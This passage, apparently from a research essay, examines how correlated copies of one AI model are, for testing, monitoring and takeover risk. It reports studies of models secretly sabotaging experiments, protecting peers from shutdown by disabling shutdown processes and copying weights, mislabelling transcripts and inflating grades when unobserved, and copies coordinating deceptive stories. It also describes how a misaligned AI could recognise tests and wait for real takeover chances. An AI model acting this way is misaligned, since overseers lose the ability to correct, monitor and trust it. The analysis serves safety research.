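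Erasing the AI's memory matters because it lets the principal screen the AI without committing in advance to deploy it at risky moments. A principal could instead leave the memory intact and choose the number of tests at random. If every number from 0 to 99 were equally likely, a misaligned AI would do best to act at once, and the principal would catch it 99% of the time. But the principal would have to be willing to deploy the AI at moments when a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. Chen and colleagues prove that if the principal can't commit to this, tests of an AI that remembers them are worthless.

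### Copies that can recognise a test

All this fails if the copy can tell tests from reality. It then behaves well in every test, however many are run, and attempts a takeover when the opportunity is real.

Partial recognition can be nearly as bad. Suppose a sign never appears in tests but appears in 10% of real opportunities. A copy that waits for the sign succeeds at least 10% of the time, however many tests the developer runs. Without the sign, 99 tests would limit its success rate to 0.37%. The sign does much less harm if it also appears in tests. If it appears in 10% of tests and 90% of real opportunities, a model facing 99 tests can succeed about 3.3% of the time, and more tests would lower that rate further.

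Chen and colleagues similarly find that screening still becomes nearly perfect with enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might receive has at least some fixed minimum chance of appearing in each test. When an AI sometimes learns for certain that it is in deployment and R is 9, enough tests will catch it almost every time only if it learns this in fewer than 10% of deployments.

Real chances to take power are probably among the hardest situations to imitate. A developer can fake a careless supervisor or an unlocked file fairly easily, but convincingly faking control over a whole data centre would be a large project. Chen and colleagues suspect that more economically valuable tasks may be harder to simulate.

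They also assume that the principal judges every test correctly, which is plausible for a mathematical proof but much less so for a long project whose results take months to appear. And they assume that the AI knows or can infer how the testing works, and that it chooses consistently enough to avoid the absent-minded driver's second thoughts. A present-day model may do neither. Its chance of misbehaving on a given occasion might be a by-product of training rather than the result of calculation. In that case, more tests would catch it more often but wouldn't make it more cautious.

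### What the copies want

Copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same interests. A thousand copies might all aim for AI systems to run the world, or each might aim for a high score on its own task. In the second case, their goals are of the same kind but concern different tasks.

Copies that share an aim for the world will see the loss of every copy as a setback, because those copies could have kept pursuing the aim. They face no prisoner's dilemma among themselves, since what one gains they all gain. They would have reason to wait for a good opportunity, and one copy might accept its own shutdown to help the others, much as some agents in the July 2026 incident gave up their own runs for other agents.

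A copy that cares only about its own task loses nothing when the developer withdraws the model the following week, so neither that shared penalty nor ruining a thousand other copies' plans would deter it. Like the system with a petty aim that Christiano described, it has no reason to wait, but few tasks would give it a reason to seize power.

How the copies reason matters most if each one wants to keep itself running. Suppose 1,000 copies each value their own survival at 1, an attempt is worth 0.3 to the copy that makes it, and each attempt has a 20% chance of getting all the copies withdrawn. A causal reasoner compares a gain of 0.3 with an expected loss of at most 0.2 and acts, whatever it expects the others to do. But if all 1,000 act, withdrawal is almost certain, and each ends up 0.7 worse off than if they had all held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, and superrational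 copies would hold back. Copies that valued one another's survival as much as their own would also hold back, under either theory, because they would put the expected loss from an attempt at up to 200.

Tests can also prevent misbehaviour more effectively if the AI wants to stay in use. In the main version of the model by Chen and colleagues, a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than behave well in deployment. If it would instead rather be deployed and behave well, enough tests will make it behave well every time. For an AI that values a successful bad action 1,000 times as much as ordinary good service, 999 tests would be enough. The developer would be safe as long as the AI remained unsure whether it was in a test, but would never find out that the AI was misaligned.

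Retraining can weaken the deterrent. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned AI might restrain itself less if it expected the developer to replace it with a model that had similar preferences. A copy that wants a particular outcome in the world would care little if its weights were withdrawn, as long as the next model would pursue the same outcome. To deter such a copy, the developer's response has to threaten that outcome as well as the copies.

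### Superorganisms and clans

Some of these ideas come from earlier writing about brain emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A group that can make another copy at any time loses little when one member sacrifices itself. Shulman thought such groups could coordinate so well that they might override human values, though they might also help solve global coordination problems.

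In *The Age of Em*, Hanson described an economy in which an employer trains one emulation for a job and then copies it a million times. He calls the copies of one person a clan. The employer would have good reason to test the original very thoroughly, because whatever the tests revealed would apply to all million workers. For the same reason, a clan's members would largely share a reputation. If one stole from a client, other clients would have reason to distrust the rest, even copies that had never met the thief. That gives members a motive to police one another, but only if they care about their own future work or the clan's.

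How much people can learn about one copy from another depends on how similar their circumstances are. The blog post *Help Me Imagine* describes someone whose copies live in separate groups and who might keep the groups similar so that what happens in one is relevant to the others. But an exact copy doing exactly the same things would provide almost no new information. Similarly, a developer that runs the same test on a thousand copies learns little about copies in other situations.

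## Experiments: how much repeated runs of one model add

Researchers often run one model many times on the same task, mostly to find out what it can do. Their results also show how much each extra copy raises the chance that at least one succeeds, a quantity the theory had to assume. The tasks are mathematics problems, programming jobs and attacks on simulated company networks. Because the researchers ask the model to do these tasks, the results measure copies' ability to do them but not their willingness.

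### Counting at least one success

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task. Researchers could estimate it by repeating batches of k runs, but that would take a lot of computing. Instead they do N runs once, count the successes, C, and work out how often a random selection of k of those runs would contain only failures:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k)

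Here "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of N. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 ways to pick five of them, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the formula for independent attempts would give 83%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models that are now long out of date up to 10,000 times per problem. One programming model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one run per fault and 56% with 250 runs per fault. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one run per fault. The first three columns of the table show these and other results from the paper. The last two show values calculated with the formulas for independent attempts and for the effective number of attempts.

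| Model and task | One run | Several runs | If independent at the one-run rate | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, software faults | 15.9% | 29.6% (5 runs) | 58% | about 2 |
| DeepSeek, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 runs) | almost 100% | about 5 |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 runs) | 86% | about 370 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 runs) | almost 100% | about 310 |

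Repeated runs helped all of these models, and helped the weakest enormously, but the gains were much smaller than the independence formula predicts. Going from 5 runs to 250 raised DeepSeek's effective number only from about two to about five.

### Why the average rises so slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow rise to differences between tasks. The runs did not influence one another, and each had the same success rate p on a given task, so the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the average failure rate over several tasks soon depends almost entirely on the hardest ones, as in this invented set of three.

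| Success rate per run (illustrative) | All fail in 1 run | All fail in 100 runs | All fail in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | about 0% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| Average of the three | 83% | 45% | 12% |

In k runs, a model will probably solve a task at least once if its success rate per run on that task is well above 1/k, and probably won't if the rate is well below 1/k. The share of tasks that the model fails in all k runs is therefore roughly the share with a success rate below 1/k. This share shrinks slowly as k grows if the benchmark has many tasks that the model almost never solves.

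Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in k cuts the failure rate by the same factor. They tested this on small Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems, and on repeated attempts to make better-known models comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems and requests, while most of the averages followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the permitted number of tries. Because no request had a success rate close to zero, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

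Each task's measured success rate corresponds to θ, the shared success rate in the earlier theory. When k copies attempt a randomly drawn task, they all have the same θ, so the earlier formula for a shared but unknown rate gives the chance that every copy fails. In the beta-binomial example, where a is 0.09, that chance follows a power law with b equal to 0.09, which is why each tenfold increase in copies cut it by only about a fifth.

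The part of the distribution of success rates nearest zero matters most for takeover and is the hardest to measure. The Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems that Brown and colleagues gave them, with 10,000 runs at each. Yet 10,000 failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 0.03%, at which a million copies would almost certainly produce at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues partly get round this by counting the tasks whose success rates are too low to measure and fitting a curve that accounts for that number. On artificial data, their method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the usual error. It still assumes that the unmeasured tasks follow the curve, which would be wrong for a defence with no flaws to exploit.

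### Long attacks on simulated networks

Attacking a network is closer to what a takeover attempt would involve than solving a mathematics problem, because it takes a model hours rather than minutes and requires many dependent steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test models on such attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest range, is a better-secured company network in which AISI planted no attack route for the models to find.

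| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
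| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the April results. The model completed an average of 22 steps over its ten runs at The Last Ones. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. We can't tell from that average whether the seven stopped at one shared obstacle or at several different ones. Some may have run out of budget, because AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (fragments of text) and found that the model was still making progress up to the cap. In Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

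AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model soon overcame that obstacle, completing Cooling Tower in three of ten runs and doubling its successes on The Last Ones. Ten runs are too few to estimate either success rate precisely, but if the Cooling Tower rate is about 30% and the runs are independent, two copies would have a 51% chance of at least one success and ten would have a 97% chance.

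On Zero Energy, by contrast, repetition would have added almost nothing for any of the three models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, all obtained with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. One copy of either Astra model was probably enough, although 12 successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, even though it can nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The number of copies therefore matters most while a model succeeds sometimes but not reliably, and on these ranges a model's successor often passed that stage within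 months.

Identical copies that all succeed can still differ in speed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If defenders needed ten hours to respond, running more copies would make it more likely that one finished in time.

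In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded in 59% of runs on average across ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of the ten at least once. Neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the hardest category of a separate test on real software and hardware. On Irregular's evasion tests, which include avoiding detection by security tools, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Because the ratio between success and detection matters, a model that has become much better at breaking in but no better at hiding gains less than its success rate suggests.

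### Different models and separately written programs

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, so an attacker may gain less than expected by using different models instead of copies of one. The study compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

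Pairs of models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. This matters for monitoring as well as for attacks, because when they used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

Agreeing on a wrong answer differs from failing together, so these percentages don't translate directly into an effective number of attempts. A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to providing that number. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation about 20% got none, so the twenty firms gave an applicant roughly the same chance of at least one interview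 as six independent firms would. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since some applicants fit a job better than others.

In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program without discussing the work with one another. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight versions failed at once. The versions were nevertheless very reliable, and six never failed.

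Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. For example, four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and several of these shared faults were in the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

Copies of one model have even less to set them apart. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, copies that were free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects copies with different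 backgrounds to vary more, which is consistent with the theoretical point that a shared situation can matter as much as shared weights.

### Copies that divide the work

Anthropic also tested whether copies find more by coordinating. It gave 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and provided a forum where they could plan and check each other's findings. For comparison, it assigned other copies to separate sections of the projects' core code, with no contact between them. The coordinated copies found 266 flaws, and the independent copies found 21.

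The gap is much smaller after accounting for differences in token use and search scope. The coordinated copies processed about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of their findings lay outside the core code, in areas the independent copies were not told to search. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. It also called them largely complementary, because only 12 flaws appeared in both lists. But those 12 make up more than half of what the independent copies found, so the two groups' findings overlapped considerably where both searched.

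The coordinated copies did choose where to search, build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which the independent copies could not do. They also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, whereas the power-law results would suggest a slowdown as the easy finds ran out. Those results concern repeated tries at a fixed set of tasks, but these copies could keep moving to new ones.

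In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that coordination would probably help more in a real attack than in this search, because many copies can act before defenders respond and one can tell another what kind of weakness to look for. But the benefit depends on how well the copies work together. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 copies build a game, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, increasingly produced conflicting changes that they then abandoned. Newer models avoided most conflicts, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent, both shared files heavily and finished most of its changes.

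### Tasks with no opponent

In all these experiments, a failed run has no consequences for the model, and pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one run succeeds. Suppose a copy completes some task once in 1,000 runs. Ten thousand runs would almost certainly include a success. But if each run also had a 1% chance of detection, and the first detection stopped every copy, the chance of a success would be only about 9%. Repetition helps most on tasks with very low success rates, but on those tasks even occasional detection removes most of the benefit.

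A model trying to avoid detection might generate many plans and act only on the best, but it would have to recognise the best plan without trying it. Brown and colleagues found that selecting correct answers was hard for 2024 models. When they raised the number of answers per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

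AISI's older ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but nobody monitored them, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Nobody repairs the network between runs either. A real defender who noticed a failed attempt could fix the weakness it targeted, which would lower the success rate of every later copy.

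Researchers have begun to add opponents to these experiments. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network and took over 11 of its 13 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. With another copy of Opus 4.6 defending, the attack lasted more than 12 hours and reached only six machines, though the researchers still counted it as a win for the attacker. A different defender, alias2-mini, hardly slowed the attacker down. These were single runs, and an earlier session with no defender had also reached only six machines, so the experiment would need many repetitions to show how much of the difference was due to the defender.

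## Experiments: whether copies share a willingness to misbehave

When a developer catches one copy misbehaving, it needs to know whether the thousands of others would all have done the same or whether only a copy in that situation would. Researchers can investigate this by putting one model through the same scenario many times and counting the runs in which it misbehaves.

### Twenty runs of one scenario

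In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in staged workplaces where they faced obstacles to their goals. It reported that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to blackmail people or leak company secrets (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026, reproduces part of Anthropic's post on the study). Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, and has since reported much lower rates of misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

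Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested then-current models in new scenarios. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its managers have overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent to further training. An AI "auditor" plays the managers and simulates the workplace. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. The table gives the results for six of them.

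| Model | Secret sabotage | Open interference | Complied or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Eleven cases of sabotage in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Zero cases in 20 is weak evidence that a model never commits sabotage, because a model that did so in 1% of such runs would still have an 82% chance of committing none in 20. Among a thousand copies of that model in the same position, about ten would commit sabotage.

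The rates also don't measure how often models do this in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario along the way, mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would provoke it. They cite one real case, in which an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

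A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so its stated suspicions made little visible difference, though the samples are very small. Recognition did seem to matter in the original blackmail scenario. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. If one copy recognises a scenario as a test, other copies given the same scenario probably will too, so repeating it many times won't correct the result.

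### Same weights, one changed sentence

Lynch and colleagues also measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its instructions. They asked a model to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts. In each transcript, Sonnet had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help run a mass-surveillance system, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". One version of the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse.

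With that warning, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also varied the warning while keeping the weights, the transcripts and the right answer the same. The rate fell to 17% when they reversed the warning, so that the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, and to 28% when they stated no consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the warning cut the rate from 74% to 3%.

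Other changes also affected how often models gave the wrong label. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label. Raising the length limit from 10,000 tokens to 32,000 increased Opus 4.8's rate from 50% to 74%, because the lower limit had cut some answers off before they reached a label.

So a copy's misconduct is evidence about how other copies would behave under the same instructions, but much weaker evidence about copies with different instructions. It may still reveal something they all share. Mythos Preview's wrong labels consistently protected refusals it judged to be right, and changing the prompt changed whether a wrong label would protect them.

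The same model can err in opposite directions. In another scenario, a company founder asks for help winding up a business and hiding a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In others it refused to help, and in at least one it went against his wishes and warned the investors, after finding a draft that told staff not to mention the true figure to them. The auditor improvises and the model chooses which files to open, so two runs that start alike can soon present the model with different situations.

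### What a 50% rate means

If a model misbehaves in half of its runs, each copy might have a 50% chance of misbehaving in any situation, or every copy might misbehave in half of the situations and none in the rest.

Let q be the chance that a copy misbehaves in one exact context. For a given overall rate of misconduct, the more q varies between contexts, the more often two copies in the same context will both misbehave. Variation in the difficulty of inputs has the same effect in Eckhardt and Lee's work. The table compares the two extremes.

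| Illustrative case | Chance in every context | Context decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of misconduct | 50% | 50% |
| Two copies in the same context both misbehave | 25% | 50% |
| Two copies in separately chosen contexts both misbehave | 25% | 25% |
| Number misbehaving out of 1,000 copies in one context | about 500 | all or none |

If copies misbehave at random, almost any test will reveal the problem quickly, and no copy is safe to use anywhere. But if misbehavior depends on context, a developer could run thousands of tests in harmless contexts and find nothing, and then a thousand copies could misbehave together when a customer's prompt triggers it. Developers similarly distinguish pervasive from context-dependent misalignment in their risk reports.

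Chance and differences in situation can also combine, which is probably common in long tasks. A copy picks a word or opens a file by chance, and the result becomes part of its context and affects everything it does afterward. The two copies' later situations then differ only because of an early random choice.

An experimenter could separate these cases by saving, say, 100 different contexts from just before the decision and running the model 100 times from each. If the outcome is random, the model will misbehave in 35 to 65 of the 100 runs from nearly every context. If it depends on the context, the counts will cluster near 0 and 100. To look for early accidents, the experimenter could rerun one bad episode from successive points and see where the rate of misconduct jumps. Editing the context one sentence at a time would then show which part matters.

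The 20-run scenarios don't allow this distinction, because the auditor's improvisation gives each run a different context. The labelling experiment comes closer, with 90 calls for each version of the prompt, or five per transcript if they were spread evenly. But an average over all 18 transcripts doesn't show whether some transcripts always received a false label. None of these counts would show whether a copy that acts at random does so on purpose, as the best strategy in the earlier testing game requires, or is merely inconsistent, because both would produce the same figures.

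### Predicting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured q directly in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call it the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that seemed harmless after one try had a small chance of producing it. Jones and colleagues wanted to use a test on a few hundred queries to predict the worst query among tens of thousands.

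Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−log p_n = C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test sample and then extend the curve. Suppose, as an illustration, that one query in 10 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase. One query in 1,000 should then exceed 1%, one in 10,000 should exceed 10%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 32%. A test of 100 queries would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong.

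Jones and colleagues first tried this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included smaller samples, 72% of forecasts were that close. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

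A second experiment resembles a fleet of copies more closely. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where a forecast is most useful. Forecasts of how many prompts would make the misaligned answer the more likely one were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

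They also calculated the chance that at least one of many queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. They assumed that the attempts were independent and let the probability differ between queries. For the dangerous requests, this chance could be high even when no query had a high probability, so rare accidents across many ordinary contexts can matter as much as one very bad context.

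The forecasts hold only if the test queries come from the same mix as those in real use. That is plausible for customer service, but a real opportunity to take power may be unlike anything in the sample. A multiple-choice answer may also be a poor guide to what a model does with real tools. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while a widely used model receives billions.

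### Traits that pass through training data

A willingness to misbehave can also spread. Cloud and colleagues described one route in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, the experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The experimenter then discards every answer that contains anything but numbers and trains a "student" model on the rest. The student was never given the instruction about cats, yet it often names the cat as its favourite animal.

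Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same base model. Their theory was that training on the teacher's output pushes a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted the students that chose the target animal more readily than every comparison student, and measured how much more likely the choice had become.

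| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a shared base model isn't strictly necessary, but the effect is far stronger with one.

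Nief and colleagues doubted that the effect is robust because they found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and not with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). When they trained on about 26,000 number lists, the student chose cats 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. When they supplied much more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference. Tang and colleagues saw transfer under full fine-tuning as well.

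Nief and colleagues also trained a student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals when the prompt called it ChatGPT, but in only 1% when the prompt called it Qwen, its real name. The figure before training was 9%. The trait was in the weights, but a test that used only the Qwen prompt would have missed it.

It is less clear how well the effect transmits traits more dangerous than a preference for certain animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that teacher models that had only been prompted passed on a simple preference in just one of the four models tested, and did not pass on the belief that AI is superior to humans. Running copies can't affect one another this way because their weights don't change. The risk arises when a developer trains a new model on an old one's output, because every copy of the new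 model then has any trait that was passed on.

### Influence through messages

Copies can also influence each other while running, as agents did in the July 2026 incident. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested subliminal influence through conversation. A particular three-digit number can make some models slightly more likely to mention a particular animal. The researchers told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number and pass the enthusiasm along. After discarding the few conversations that mentioned the animal, they asked all six agents about their favourite animals.

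Conversation about any number changed the answers somewhat, so the special numbers should be compared with random ones. For lions, the response rate in the first agent was 20 times as high with the special numbers as with random ones, but in the sixth agent it was only twice as high. By the end of the chain, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on honesty was smaller still. In a chain of three agents answering questions about common misconceptions, numbers chosen to encourage false answers lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 points in the third, relative to numbers chosen to encourage true ones. An explicit instruction to misbehave lowered accuracy by 15 points. Weckbecker and colleagues used small models and told the first agent to spread its preference, so their results are weak evidence about a working team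 of agents. But the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so such a message would affect copies of one model more than a group of different models.

Ordinary persuasion has had larger effects. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) implanted a belief in one agent in a team of six that was writing software, such as a love of whales or the conviction that AI should dominate people. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly argued for the belief at the end. The belief in AI dominance spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign beliefs spread more widely. Even converted agents rarely did anything seriously harmful.

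In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memories afterwards, keeping only their files. Agents that had copied the message into a file that becomes part of their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for those that had saved it elsewhere. The message spreads if each agent carrying it passes it to more than one other on average, which at 55% would take two meetings with different agents. But the beliefs often became milder as agents retold them, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Some warned agents even persuaded agents carrying the message to delete it.

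The messages had evolved over many rounds of selection, mostly against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents had little else to do. Agents with tasks often failed to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that such messages had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. Agents can also influence each other less deliberately. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary instructions became more antisocial from playing competitive games with others, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse.

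These experiments show a source of correlation that tests on isolated copies can't detect. Even if a thousand copies each behave well alone, one that encounters a situation that triggers misbehavior could recruit the others. Susceptibility varies so much between models that a team of copies of one model may be nearly immune or almost entirely vulnerable.

### Protecting or exposing other models

The one-try claim depends on someone noticing the first copy that misbehaves, and AIs increasingly do that monitoring. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown without being asked. All the models it evaluated did so at least sometimes. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes or copied the other model's weights. According to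 Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some graded the other model honestly when they thought people were watching but inflated its scores otherwise.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the main finding on five of the models. It also confirmed that they resist more when they have worked well with the other model before. But it found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. According to Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the original research, and her colleagues also suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or applying their training against causing harm too broadly. Whatever the motive, a monitor that covers for a saboteur is a problem for the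 developer.

The scenarios were again staged, though a follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reproduced the behaviour in two real coding tools. The results also don't show that a model protects its own copies more than it protects other models.

The labelling experiment suggests that shared values could have that effect. Claude models often gave false labels to protect another Claude model's refusals, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. Still, a monitor that shares an agent's objections may excuse the acts they lead to. When Lynch and colleagues let the judges decline to give a label, the Claude judges did so in most cases, but 4% to 27% of their answers were still false, depending on the model.

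### Agreeing on a story without communicating

An investigator who suspects a model of lying can question several copies separately and compare their answers. *Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models*, a small experiment by a first-time alignment researcher, tested whether copies could defeat this check. The researcher asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, 100 times each to invent an excuse for late homework. In a second version, the researcher also told the model that other copies were answering the same question and that it should give the answer most likely to match theirs.

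The most common type of excuse rose from 39% to 75% of GPT-4o's answers and from 66% to 91% of o3's. Nearly all of o3's matching answers mentioned a fever, the flu or a stomach bug. Ten copies questioned separately would all give the same type of excuse about 39% of the time at the 91% rate, compared with less than 2% of the time at 66%.

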